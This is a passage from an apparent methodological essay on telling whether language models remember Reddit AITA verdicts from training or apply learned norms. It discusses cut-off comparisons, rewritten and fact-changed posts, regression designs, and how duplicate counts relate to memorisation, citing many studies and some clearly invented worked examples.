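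A drop in performance after the cut-off may not rule out recall just because it isn't statistically significant. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) tested how well models ranked candidate drug targets, using AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. AUROC was only 0.007 lower after the models' cut-offs than before, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.035 to a rise of 0.021. According to the study, a larger fall could have been hidden because the cut-offs were approximate and some clinical trials were announced before a cut-off but started after it.

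### Other changes that look like recall or hide it

The forum's norms drift, so a model trained on older threads will agree less with new verdicts even if it never relied on remembering them. Plotting agreement by month can help separate the two effects, because drift should lower agreement gradually, while lost recall should cause a sudden drop at the cut-off. But a cut-off as blurred as Claude Sonnet 4's could make that drop look gradual too.

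The evaluator can also pick a false cut-off, a year or more before the real one, and compare agreement on threads from either side of it. The model could have trained on both sets, so a large difference would suggest that something other than the cut-off affects agreement.

Posters can also have a chatbot write or polish their stories, and newer samples probably contain more of these posts. Agreement could rise if a chatbot's orderly account is easier for a model to judge, or fall if polishing removes the detail that would have made commenters blame the poster. Filtering with AI-text detectors would introduce the detectors' mistakes. It is simpler to choose two periods after chatbots became popular, although the share of AI-written posts may still differ between them.

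If someone reposts a famous story after the cut-off, the model may remember the original verdict, and the comparison will then underestimate recall. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) points out a similar problem in fact-checking, where a claim made after the cut-off can concern an event from before it. In that paper, Llama 3.1 8B was right about 69 percent of claims made after the cut-off and 63 percent of those made before it.

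Comparing the wording of new threads with an archive of older ones will catch the closest copies. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this within r/Jokes, grouping jokes whose five-word sequences overlapped by at least 80 percent and keeping one from each group. An evaluator can also catch retellings by using sentence embeddings, as when cleaning the data for a norm-only predictor.

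A post's vocabulary can reveal its date, which is a problem if the date is related to the label. Spangher and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained classifiers to predict which posts moderators had removed from nine other subreddits. The removed posts covered eleven months, while the kept posts came from a separate collection covering one to six days per subreddit. References to news events from those days helped the classifiers identify the kept posts.

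To repair the data, Spangher and colleagues sampled kept posts evenly from each fortnight of the eleven months and removed moderation notices from both groups. The AUROC of a simple classifier based on short character sequences fell from 0.806 to 0.760 for five humour-related subreddits and from 0.834 to 0.808 for four subreddits with longer writing. The full model's score fell by 0.02 to 0.03, which they attribute to losing information about dates.

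An AITA evaluator could easily make the same mistake because YTA threads are scarcer. Collecting enough of them might take three years of posts, while a single month would supply plenty of NTA threads. A norm-only predictor trained on that sample could use a post's date to guess its verdict. The model under test would also be more likely to have trained on one label's threads than the other's, depending on which month supplied the NTA threads. Sampling equal numbers of YTA and NTA threads from each fortnight avoids both problems.

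### Making the cut-off the experimental variable

Models from different developers differ in much more than their cut-offs. Arunkumar and colleagues reduced this problem by using ChronoGPT, a family of small language models with about 1.55 billion parameters each. The family has one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, trained only on text from before the end of that year. The versions share the same design and training recipe, so they differ in little besides their cut-offs.

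Arunkumar and colleagues asked each model whether US economic growth had been above 2 percent in each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, giving it no information except the date. Random guessing should give an AUROC of 0.5, but the version whose training ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on later quarters, which its training data couldn't have covered. A model's answers can be biased for particular periods in ways that happen to match the outcomes.

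Tests for memory of AITA threads should therefore compare a model's agreement with the verdicts to that of a model that judges the same threads but couldn't have trained on them, rather than to chance.

To get such a baseline, Arunkumar and colleagues answered each question with a ChronoGPT version whose training had ended before the outcome was known. Together, these versions scored 0.48, while seven ordinary open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of the seven scored significantly higher than the baseline, which is good evidence that they remembered which years had strong growth. But most of the ordinary models were also larger. After correction for multiple comparisons, none scored significantly higher than the 2024 version of ChronoGPT, whose training covered nearly all the outcomes.

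The test within model families, which covered three versions of ChronoGPT and two of a similar family called DatedGPT, was inconclusive. The difference in AUROC between quarters before and after a version's training cut-off ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and every confidence interval included zero. Comparing successive versions on the quarters between their cut-offs kept the questions the same, but left only 16 to 20 questions per comparison.

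Memory also had no detectable effect when Arunkumar and colleagues used the models' readings of central-bank documents in forecasts of economic growth. Models whose training data could have included the outcomes reduced the forecast error by at most 3.4 percent compared with the memory-free baseline, and the test could reliably detect only reductions of 8.8 percent or more. Asking a model directly about an outcome may therefore reveal a memory that has little influence on its other answers, and the same could be true of a remembered AITA verdict.

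Arunkumar and colleagues also tested a common shortcut called Min-K%, which scores a text by how improbable the model finds its least likely words. Those words should be less improbable in a text from the training data. But the scores mostly reflected a document's period and type. Among documents of the same type and year, they couldn't reliably separate those found in OLMo-2's training data from the rest (AUROC 0.54). Sorting AITA threads by these scores could therefore separate them by age rather than by whether the model had seen them.

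AITA would suit this experiment better than economic data in one respect, because it can supply thousands of threads posted between two versions' cut-offs. The earlier version would correspond to A in the invented example, and the later version to B. But models as small as ChronoGPT may judge long stories too poorly for a useful comparison, and the evaluator would have to confirm that their training text included AITA threads. A family of larger dated models would be better, but the later version would still have learned newer norms along with the threads.

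## Rewriting posts: removing the forum's style and changing the facts

Threads from before and after a cut-off are always different stories, so some of the difference in agreement may come from the stories themselves. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing a thread with an edited version of itself. The edit can rewrite the post so that it no longer reads like AITA, or change what happened so that the forum's verdict no longer fits. Researchers have mostly changed the style of AITA posts, although changing the facts is a better test of recall.

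### Four versions of one thread

Combining the two changes gives four versions of each thread. In an invented example, a poster sold a bicycle that a flatmate kept in the hallway, and the forum answered YTA. The original post includes "She was away for the weekend and I needed the space." To change the facts, the evaluator replaces this with "She moved out eight months ago and ignored five messages asking her to collect it." The flatmate's anger still makes sense, but the poster now has a good defence. To change the wording, the evaluator retells both versions without the bracketed ages, the acronyms and the closing question.

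| | Same facts | Facts changed to clear the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Forum's wording | Learned norms: YTA. Thread recall: YTA. | Learned norms: **NTA**. Thread recall: **YTA**. |
| New wording | Learned norms: YTA, unless the model needs the forum's style to apply them. Thread recall: YTA if the model remembers the gist, otherwise no effect. | Learned norms: NTA, with the same exception. Thread recall: YTA only if the model recognises the story and overlooks the change. |

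The two explanations predict clearly opposite verdicts only when the evaluator keeps the forum's wording and changes the facts. If the model still gives the old verdict, changing the wording as well shows whether that verdict was tied to the original sentences.

The example starts from a YTA thread so that a model guessing the usual NTA can't be mistaken for one that remembers the verdict.

### Retelling posts without the forum's language

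*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce eleven edited versions of each of 2,939 posts. Three had small edits, such as a deleted sentence or a change in the weather. Two retold the post without forum language. One of these was in the first person and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and the other was in the third person, about "the main person". The other six versions contained a sentence meant to sway the judge. Four models judged every version, and the paper counted how often a model's verdict differed from its most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

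| Model | Changed after small edits | Changed after retellings | Three runs on the original not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

The researchers treat the last column as the noise level and conclude that small edits have no effect beyond it. But that column counts posts on which any of three runs differed, while the other columns count single runs that differed from the majority. If a model departs from its usual verdict in one run out of ten, three runs fail to agree 27 percent of the time, but a fourth run differs from their majority only about 12 percent of the time. The noise level to compare with the 7.5 percent is therefore probably between 3 and 6 percent, so small edits may have a slight effect.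 The effect of the retellings is well above the noise on either measure.

Third-person retellings changed more verdicts (27.3 percent) than first-person ones (21.3 percent). Both moved verdicts from blaming only one side towards ESH and NAH. A neutral account leaves out much of the poster's slant, so a careful judge might also divide the blame more evenly.

The retellings also came with a different question. For the originals, the prompt named the subreddit and offered the labels YTA, NTA, ESH, NAH and INFO. For the retellings, it offered labels such as "Main_At_Fault", although the third-person prompt still asked whether the main person was "the asshole". In a separate test on 100 unedited posts, 22.5 percent of verdicts changed when the researchers moved the instructions to the system message, a separate part of the input that usually holds the developer's instructions. That figure isn't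 directly comparable to the 24.3 percent, because the sample had equal numbers of posts that GPT-4.1 had judged YTA, NTA, ESH and NAH, and so contained more borderline cases than the full dataset. Even so, some of the changes after retellings probably came from the new question. An evaluator can separate the two effects by pairing each version of the post with each version of the question.

The researchers counted a verdict as changed when it differed from the model's own earlier verdict, so some changes may have moved a model closer to the forum. Models that changed their verdicts on 24.3 percent of posts could therefore agree with the forum more often, less often or just as often as before.

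The rates at which each original verdict changed are less reliable. One passage gives 30.2 percent for NAH, while another gives 54.0 percent, along with 50.6 percent for ESH, 29.8 percent for YTA and 8.9 percent for NTA. The second passage's figures can't all be averages over the eleven edits. NTA made up 55.6 percent of the original verdicts, so even if all the others had changed only 29.8 percent of the time, the overall rate would be about 18 percent, higher than the reported 12.4 percent. NTA was probably still the most stable verdict, since it also changed least when the researchers varied the prompt, but the exact percentages, including the 8.9, are a poor basis for planning a study.

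### Were the posts new to the models?

The posts date from January to March 2025, and the researchers do not give the models' training cut-offs. Qwen2.5 and the original DeepSeek V3 came out in 2024, so their training data could not have included the posts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen thought that the training data of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably excluded threads from the same three months. The posts were therefore probably not in any of the four models' training data.

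If so, lost recall can't explain the verdicts that changed after the retellings, and the models were reacting to the genre, the point of view, the question or something else the rewriter altered. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* includes no older threads, so it can't show whether retelling changes more verdicts when a model has trained on the posts.

### Removing the labels

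The researchers also gave the models posts with no instructions, and GPT-4.1-mini sorted the free-form replies into the five verdicts. On the 100 unedited posts, 55 percent of these verdicts differed from the ones the models gave when they had to choose a label. In the larger sample of 1,200 edited and unedited posts, the share of YTA verdicts fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. Among the verdicts that changed on whether the poster was to blame, 775 switched to clearing the poster and 100 switched to blaming the poster.

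Sorting errors may explain part of this fall. GPT-4.1-mini assigned 40 percent of the replies in a validation sample to the "no verdict" category, while human raters assigned only 15 to 19 percent, so it may have put some mild criticism of posters there instead of under YTA. However, its labels closely matched the raters' on whether a reply blamed the poster, so sorting errors are unlikely to explain the whole fall.

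Removing the labels reduced blame a great deal on posts that the models probably hadn't seen, so the fall can occur without recall. Models tend to reassure people when giving advice, but a list of labels prompts them to act as judges. Recall could still contribute to the fall on old threads, because commenters wrote "YTA" beneath the original posts, and asking for that label could bring back a remembered verdict when asking for advice would not. To test this, an evaluator should remove the labels for both old and new threads and compare the two falls in blame.

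### Hiding where a post came from

To reduce the influence of memorised patterns, Russo and colleagues built their Moral Dilemma Dataset only from the 1,618 of 22,451 retellings (7.2 percent) that GPT-4o-mini did not identify as AITA posts in any of three checks.

The 7.2 percent pass rate doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini could reliably tell AITA posts from others, because the rule is strict. If the model had answered yes at random 58 percent of the time, about 7 percent of posts would still have passed all three checks (0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.074).

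GPT-4o-mini flagged about 93 percent of the retellings as coming from the forum at least once, even though the posts were newer than its training data. Since it couldn't have been trained on these threads, it was responding to the kind of story they told.

A model with gist memory might also recognise the bicycle thread from a dry third-person summary that no longer sounds like Reddit. The filter would keep this summary even though the model remembered the verdict. An evaluator could test for recognition by asking for a detail that the retelling leaves out, such as the colour of the bicycle or what the poster did with the money. If the model supplies these details more often for old threads than for new ones, it is probably recognising some of the old threads.

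The filter also changes the sample. Posts that no longer look like AITA after a retelling may have been unusual to begin with, or may have lost something important. One published example describes an injured woman whose husband refuses to help in the house and threatens to leave, but it mentions nothing she did that a forum could condemn. Another describes a 16-year-old cashier whose older sister, a supervisor, writes her up for breaking a rule. The models had to decide whether "the main actor's behavior" was acceptable, but the main actor could be either sister. If a model judged the sister who hadn't written the post, its answer would count as disagreement even if it saw the quarrel as the forum did.

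An evaluator who uses such a filter should therefore report verdict shares, consensus, topics and length before and after filtering. Scoring the rejected retellings would also help, because a difference in agreement between them and the accepted ones would show how much the filter affects the result.

### What agreement by consensus level means here

Russo and colleagues asked each model for as many judgments of a dilemma as humans had given. They then compared how often commenters and the model judged the conduct acceptable, rather than whether the model gave the winning verdict. If 60 percent of commenters rate the conduct acceptable and the model rates it acceptable in 90 percent of its answers, the gap is 30 points. The gap averaged about 25 points for the best single models and 22 for a panel that combined several models, and it grew as commenters became more divided.

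A model can give the winning verdict every time and still have a large gap. If dilemmas are spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent consensus, a program that always gave the majority verdict would have an average gap of 25 points, the same as the best single models. Its gap would be about 5 points on the clearest dilemmas and 45 on the most divided. The GPT models' gap on the most divided dilemmas was smaller, at 34 points, so they reproduced at least a little of the disagreement. A model with a perfect record on official verdicts could have the same average gap as one with a mediocre record, so the best single models' 25 points can't be compared with agreement figures such as GPT-4's.

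The consensus groups may also be mislabelled. Russo and colleagues describe them as fixed ranges, such as 50 to 60 percent, but each of the five groups contains 323 or 324 dilemmas. Fixed ranges would almost never produce such equal numbers, so the researchers probably ranked the dilemmas by consensus and divided them into fifths. If so, the trend would remain, but the boundaries of each group would be uncertain.

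### Does it help to name the forum?

If a model can infer which norms to apply from a forum's style, it might also infer them from the forum's name. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VASTU* on 15 Reddit communities, though not AITA. They gave models comments from 2016 and 2017 and asked whether each was among the community's most upvoted. Adding the subreddit's name and description raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.61, where guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini improved by only 0.01. Naming a forum may help more than this, because Goyal and colleagues describe their basic prompt as already containing the subreddit's description.

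A much smaller classifier, trained separately on each community's comments, averaged 0.74. The language models had probably trained on plenty of Reddit text, but they were still worse at predicting what each community rewards. AITA may be easier for them because its commenters write their verdicts in the text, while upvotes are stored separately and may be missing from training data.

Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, had two Gemini models write reactions to news about COVID-19 as members of 207 Reddit communities. Naming the subreddit helped the models reproduce a community's general mood, such as how negative its members usually were, but helped much less with reactions to particular articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the attitude right 63 percent of the time without the name and 62 percent with it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview improved from 59 to 63 percent. With the name, the newer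 model's tone became more accurate in 95 communities and less accurate in 75. The older model's tone worsened in slightly more communities than it improved.

Only Russo and colleagues tried something similar with AITA dilemmas. They asked models to answer as a forum member of a given age and gender, and the average gap was 29 points, slightly larger than the GPT models' gap without a persona. Their published prompt mentions a Reddit user who discusses moral dilemmas but doesn't name AITA, so this is weak evidence about the effect of naming the forum. Giving models lists of the values that commenters cited on similar topics reduced the gap from 22 to 8 points. But those values came from the same dataset, so comments on the test dilemmas may have contributed to the lists.

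On AITA, naming the forum might likewise cue the base rates of its verdicts without revealing the verdict on a particular thread. An evaluator could test this by asking a model for verdicts with and without the forum's name, defining the five labels both times. If the name increased agreement equally on old and new threads, that would suggest learned norms. A larger increase on old threads would suggest that the name also helps the model recall them.

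### Changing the facts

A contrast set pairs test items with slightly edited copies that have different correct answers. It shows whether a model responds to the detail that changes the answer. A model that has memorised an item will tend to get the original right and the edited copy wrong.

*Hubble* (2025) shows this using models trained on text into which researchers had deliberately inserted test questions. Some came from WinoGrande, a set of short sentences in which the model must work out whom or what a word refers to. WinoGrande questions come in pairs that differ slightly and have opposite answers. The researchers inserted only one question from each pair, and what the models learned from it did not carry over to the other. Editing an AITA thread should expose the same behaviour.

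Old answers also persist in commercial models. *LastingBench* (2025) rewrote questions to contradict the originals and let models answer "I don't know". Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40 percent of the rewritten questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several texts. The model may have memorized some of these questions, but a model can also give an old answer because it learned the subject from other texts, misreads the new version or relies on a passage that still supports the old answer.

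*MatheMagic* (2025) shows that a model can persist in its usual answer without recalling a test item. The study changed the rules of arithmetic and asked models to calculate under the new ones. They gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain because they were relying on arithmetic in general. A model judging AITA posts can rely on a forum norm in the same way. If the forum almost always condemns people who sell other people's belongings, a model may still blame the seller of the bicycle after reading about the five ignored messages, even if it never saw the thread.

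The size of the edit also matters. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) reports that performance on memorised text collapses after tiny disturbances, such as random changes to 2 percent of the data, while performance on text the model has not memorised declines gradually. The paper illustrates this with GPT-4o completing a Shakespeare poem and a recent BBC text. Disturbing the wording can stop a model from recalling a text. In contrast sets, memory instead makes an answer too stable, because changing one fact and leaving the other sentences alone can let the model recall the text and repeat an answer that is now wrong. An evaluator should therefore keep factual edits short, or the model may no longer recognise the thread.

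A verdict also differs from the next line of a poem in that a model can still give one when it no longer recognises the post. A gradual fall in agreement could therefore hide the sudden loss of a remembered verdict, so random typing errors are a weaker test on AITA than changes to the facts.

Any edit can move a verdict, even if it has nothing to do with the conflict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories about things such as a foul smell in the instructions before 250 AITA posts. Compared with no story, unpleasant stories raised Gemma 3 4B's average probability of answering ESH by 7.1 points, and neutral stories raised it by about 2.7. The stories had no reliable effect on GPT-4.1's ESH verdicts. To account for such effects, the evaluator should make a second copy of each thread with an edit of similar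 length in the same place that changes nothing important. In the bicycle post, the new sentence might be "She was away for the weekend, which was unusually warm, and I needed the space."

### Worked example: how much persistence suggests recall?

In an invented example, an evaluator takes 1,000 YTA threads from before a model's cut-off and 1,000 matched ones from after it, then edits one sentence in each so that the poster is no longer at fault. The evaluator counts how often the model still answers YTA, first with the forum's wording and then with both versions of each thread retold in neutral language.

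| Facts changed to clear the poster | Old threads: still YTA | New threads: still YTA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's wording | 18% | 13% | 5 points |
| New wording | 14% | 13% | 1 point |

The model can't remember the new threads, so the 13 percent must have other causes. The model may be stricter than the people who approved the edits, it may have missed the new sentence, or the edit may not have cleared the poster. If these causes affect the old threads equally, they account for 13 of the 18 points, leaving at most 5 that could come from recall. An evaluator who tested only old threads might have attributed all 18 to recall.

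The 5-point estimate is an upper limit because older threads may differ in ways the matching missed, perhaps by containing more conflicts on which the forum's norms are rigid. With 1,000 threads in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 8 points. With 300, it would include zero.

Retelling the edited threads reduces the difference from 5 points to 1, which suggests that about 4 points depended on the original wording. This would happen if a few remembered phrases led the model to recall the verdict. The remaining point could come from memory of the gist, a difference between the groups or chance.

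Recall could contribute either more or less than those 5 points to the model's score on unedited threads. It could contribute more because the edited posts reveal a remembered verdict only when it outweighs the new facts. Memory of a thread might settle a close case in the original post, but be outweighed when the edited post says that the flatmate had moved out. Recall could contribute less because the model would have answered YTA on some of the original posts without remembering them.

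### Checking the rewrites

These calculations assume that the rewriter changed only what it was supposed to. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* includes one of the few published audits of rewritten AITA posts. Two reviewers read 100 edited posts and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict. But one reviewer found unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, and they agreed on only 75 of the 100, so both flagged only one post and at least one of them flagged 26. The reviewers evidently had different ideas of what counts as an unintended change.

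The audit may also have included few retellings, which require the most rewriting. If the sample was spread evenly over the eleven kinds of edit, only about 18 of the 100 were retellings. Wang found that 52 percent of another set of retold posts had lost important details. A looser question can leave many such losses undetected, because a retelling can preserve the core conflict and still omit the fact that decided the verdict.

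Some of the published edits did more than their descriptions suggest:

- To make a poster sound more confident, the rewriter removed "I felt bad for blowing up". Remorse can affect how much blame someone deserves.
- As an example of deleting a non-essential sentence, it removed a woman's height, age and weight from a post about body image.
- In a post about a girlfriend's caffeine habit, it replaced the closing "Am I the asshole" question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Three of the four models changed from NAH to YTA. The edit removed a marker of the forum's style and made the poster less sympathetic at the same time, so it belongs in neither column of a two-by-two design.

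Third-person retellings also hide the poster's gender by calling the poster "the main person". The forum's commenters tend to judge self-described men more harshly, so a model that had learned this tendency might change its verdict only because the gender is missing.

A more useful audit starts before the rewriting, when someone lists the facts the verdict depends on. Reviewers then check whether each fact is present, missing or altered in the rewritten post. For edits that should change the verdict, other people judge the edited post without knowing the original verdict. This step is essential because the forum never voted on the new version. If the edit excuses the poster without putting anyone else at fault, the right label is NAH, so it is safer to count both NAH and NTA as clearing the poster.

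The evaluator should also have the rewriter paraphrase each post in the forum's style. If these paraphrases change as many verdicts as the neutral retellings do, the changes probably come from rewriting itself and the loss of forum style matters little. The rewriter shouldn't be one of the models under test, since a model may respond differently to its own prose. The researchers who used Gemini 2.5 Flash excluded it from judging for this reason.

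Both old and new threads need auditing. In the worked example, suppose the edit failed to clear the poster in 8 percent of the old threads and 5 percent of the new ones. If the model correctly answered YTA to all of those, failed edits would explain 3 of the 5 points. Detecting that difference in failure rates takes roughly 1,000 threads per group, so an audit of 100 from each would be far too small. With 1,000 threads in each group, it makes more sense for people to judge every edited post and for the evaluator to drop any that still deserve the old verdict.

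## Testing unexpected verdicts and widely copied threads

On most AITA threads, learned norms and thread recall lead to the same answer, so an evaluator who wants to separate them needs threads with unexpected verdicts. Suppose the forum blamed a poster who refused to babysit for a sister, although the norm-only predictor gave YTA a probability of 10 percent. A model that relies on learned norms will probably answer NTA, while one that remembers the thread can match the verdict. To collect such threads, an evaluator can count a verdict as unexpected if the predictor gave it a probability below a set limit, such as 20 percent. The evaluator should choose the limit before anyone looks at the model's answers.

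### A large effect on a few threads

In this invented example, 8 percent of 1,000 threads have unexpected verdicts. Recall raises the model's agreement by 25 percentage points on those threads and doesn't change it on the rest.

| Threads | Number | Agreement without recall | Agreement with recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected verdict | 920 | 75% | 75% |
| Unexpected verdict | 80 | 20% | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 70.6% | 72.6% |

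Overall agreement rises by only 2 points (0.08 × 25). Detecting a 2-point difference between old and new threads would take about 8,000 threads in each group, by the sample-size formula used for the cut-off comparison. Detecting the 25-point difference takes about 55 unexpected verdicts in each group, which an evaluator would find among roughly 700 ordinary threads.

Many unexpected verdicts will be flukes, since the official verdict is the label on a single comment. This makes them more useful for detecting remembered threads, because a careful reader couldn't predict a fluke from the story. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used programming tasks designed to have similarly unpredictable answers. The right one of four choices depended on a private fact that nobody could infer from the task. Singh trained one copy of a model on the facts for half the tasks and another copy on the facts for the other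 half, then tested both copies on all the tasks. Accuracy was about 25 percent, the same as guessing, on tasks whose facts a copy hadn't seen. It was 3.2 to 10.7 points higher on tasks whose facts the copy had seen, depending on the model and the type of task, and only exposure to the facts could explain the gain.

Most unexpected AITA verdicts will be YTA, so a model can do well on them by answering YTA to nearly every thread, without remembering any, while a model that usually sides with the asker will do badly even if it remembers some. The test therefore also needs threads that the predictor rated just as likely to get NTA and that did get it.

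### A regression that isolates recall

A regression can make this comparison across all the threads at once. With ESH and NAH merged into the two main labels or left out, the equation is

P(model answers YTA) = a + b × score + c × verdict + d × exposure + e × (verdict × exposure)

Here "score" is the norm-only predictor's probability of YTA, and "verdict" is 1 if the forum answered YTA and 0 if it answered NTA. In the simplest version, "exposure" is 1 for threads posted before the training cut-off and 0 for later ones.

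The coefficient b measures how closely the model follows the norms that the predictor learned. A positive c means that the model tends to match the forum's verdict even among threads with the same score, perhaps because it reads the stories better than the predictor does. The coefficient d measures whether the model generally blames posters more or less in older threads. The coefficient e, which is the evidence for recall, measures how much more the actual verdict influences the model's answer when the model could have trained on the thread.

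The next table continues the invented example. It shows how often the model answers YTA on threads that the predictor scored at about 10 percent.

| | Forum answered NTA | Forum answered YTA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threads | 8% | 20% | 12 points |
| Old threads | 8% | 45% | 37 points |

For these threads c is 0.12 and e is 0.25. The equation assumes that e is the same at every score, but recall can change more answers where the norms predict the wrong verdict, so e should be estimated separately for threads with low, middling and high scores. The predictor should also be trained on other threads from both periods. If it has learned only the older norms, its scores will be less accurate for new threads, c will compensate for that inaccuracy, and the estimate of e will be too low.

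Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, used a similar regression on stock prices. They had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, judge whether each of 91,357 news headlines was good or bad for a company's shares. To measure recall, they separately gave the model only the company and the date and asked whether the price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. The recall score was the combined probability the model gave to "up" and "down".

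On July 28, 2020, for example, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares more than tripled the next day. The model assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "up" when given only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date.

Favourable headlines predicted returns 0.14 percentage points higher than neutral headlines did when the recall score was zero, and 0.30 points higher when it was one. The difference was highly significant (t = 3.64). Gao and colleagues attribute it to memory, but days with heavy news coverage may also have had larger price moves, so the same correct judgment would be followed by a larger return.

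For headlines from after the cut-off, the effect of recall was no longer significant (t = 1.06). This is weak confirmation, because the recall score was below 0.0001 on all 7,806 later questions, which left almost no variation for the regression. The fall in the score is more persuasive, since before the cut-off the model had been almost certain that it knew the direction on about 23 percent of the company-days.

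An AITA version of the recall question could give the model a thread's title and month and ask what the forum decided, again allowing "unknown". Titles hint at the verdict, so a model may answer without remembering the thread. Its rate of definite answers on new threads would show how often it does this.

### Why the comparison needs unseen threads

Without the new threads, an evaluator would have attributed all 37 points in the example to recall. The predictor is a small classifier, and a more capable model may easily infer a verdict that the classifier rated unlikely. For example, the poster who refused to babysit may have promised to do it, then cancelled an hour before the sister's surgery. A model that takes this detail into account will answer YTA whether or not the thread was in its training data.

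A score on a test for memorized text can be misleading on its own. The Data Contamination Quiz mixes an original passage with slightly altered copies and asks the model to pick the original. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) gave it to two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and Jev-1.14, using 200 published descriptions of places. Both picked the original slightly more often than the 25 percent expected from guessing, which could have been mistaken for faint memory. But the researchers had also written 200 unpublished descriptions for comparison.

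| Model | Picked the original: published | Picked the original: never published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 26.1% | 26.0% |
| Jev-1.14 | 28.6% | 30.6% |

The models seem to have been slightly biased toward unaltered prose. AITA threads from after the cut-off serve the same purpose as the unpublished descriptions, but have the disadvantage of coming from a different period.

### Counting copies

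Whether a thread predates the cut-off is a crude measure of exposure, because a thread retold on twenty websites had many more chances to be memorized than one that nobody shared. If recall contributes to agreement, models should agree with unexpected verdicts more often as the number of copies increases.

*FictionalQA* (2025) calls the link between repetition and memorization in language models the most widely corroborated result in the field. According to *Merlin* (2026), Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that memorization rises log-linearly with the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. Kandpal and colleagues, among others, showed the same year that removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorization. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a steeper relation, in which memorization grows faster than the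 number of copies and models seldom memorize rarely duplicated text. Sorting threads into groups with no known copies, a few copies and many copies would show the trend without assuming its shape.

These studies mostly observed text that happened to be repeated, and such text may be easier to memorize for other reasons. *Hubble* avoids this problem by randomly choosing how often to insert each text, from 0 to 256 times. On three sets of test questions, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy in models trained on 100 billion tokens. The same number of copies had less effect when the training data was five times larger, while larger models needed fewer copies. Commercial models are much larger and have far more training data, so we can't infer from *Hubble* how many copies of an AITA thread they need to memorize it.

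The study also compared passages from popular and unpopular books, inserted equally often. The researchers expected models to memorize the popular books better because other texts discuss them. The smaller models showed no noticeable difference, and the larger ones showed only a slight one. If AITA threads work the same way, fame affects how well a thread is memorized mainly by producing more copies of it.

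Many of those copies are retellings. *Merlin* cites work by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye in which near-duplicates contributed about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact duplicates, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models forming a memory from texts that only partly overlap. A retelling in entirely new words may contribute less, though the evidence in *Hubble* is mixed. Models trained on differently worded versions of a biography could supply the person's details, but models trained on paraphrases of exam questions failed to answer the originals. It is unclear whether a verdict is more like a biographical detail or an exam answer.

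Researchers also have to judge exposure separately for each model. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) used the contamination quiz on online posts containing queer slang. It estimated verbatim memorization at 57 to 62 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 to 17 percent for Llama 4 Scout and zero for Qwen3-32B. Claude's figure could partly reflect the preference for unaltered prose that the unpublished descriptions revealed, but the models differ so much that a count of copies on the web can't measure exposure equally well for all of them.

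Exposure to a thread also doesn't guarantee that a model will give the forum's verdict, as the many wrong answers on ELEPHANT's older YTA threads suggest. Singh likewise distinguishes between having seen an item and being changed by it. A flat trend across the groups therefore wouldn't prove that the model had never trained on the threads.

### Popular threads are different threads

A model could agree more often with the verdicts on widely copied threads even if it had seen none of them. People share stories that are vivid and easy to take sides on, so these threads probably have clearer culprits and higher consensus than obscure ones. They probably also include more NTA verdicts, and both differences would raise agreement.

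Matching on verdict, consensus and the norm-only score removes some of the difference. The rest calls for popular threads from after the cut-off, which share the appeal of the older ones but not their place in the training data. In another invented example, the popular and obscure threads have the same mix of verdicts:

| | Obscure threads | Popular threads | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut-off | 70% | 77% | 7 points |
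| After the cut-off | 69% | 73% | 4 points |

Popular threads seem to be about 4 points easier even without copying, which leaves 3 points that copying could explain. For this comparison, the evaluator should define popularity by something that settles quickly, such as a thread's score after a week. Copies keep accumulating for years, so a recent thread with few copies may be as popular as an old one with many.

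Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, made this kind of comparison with questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. They gave six models 3,000 yes-or-no questions, with no other information, and asked for probabilities. Half the questions were settled by the end of 2024 and half after mid-2025. They measured the forecasts with the Brier score, on which lower is better.

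Performance did not drop sharply at the cut-off, and all six models did slightly better on the later questions. Those questions were a little easier, as shown by a constant forecast based on how often the answer was yes, which scored 0.216 on them and 0.233 on the earlier ones (lower is better). Even after allowing for this, there was no consistent loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5's advantage over the constant forecast shrank from 0.037 to 0.030, while Claude Opus 4.1's grew from 0.022 to 0.033.

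The pattern changed when the researchers sorted questions by how much money people had bet. The figures below are the Brier score on the most heavily traded third minus the score on the least traded third, so a negative number means the heavily traded questions were easier.

| Model | Earlier questions | Later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.026 | +0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.005 | +0.018 |
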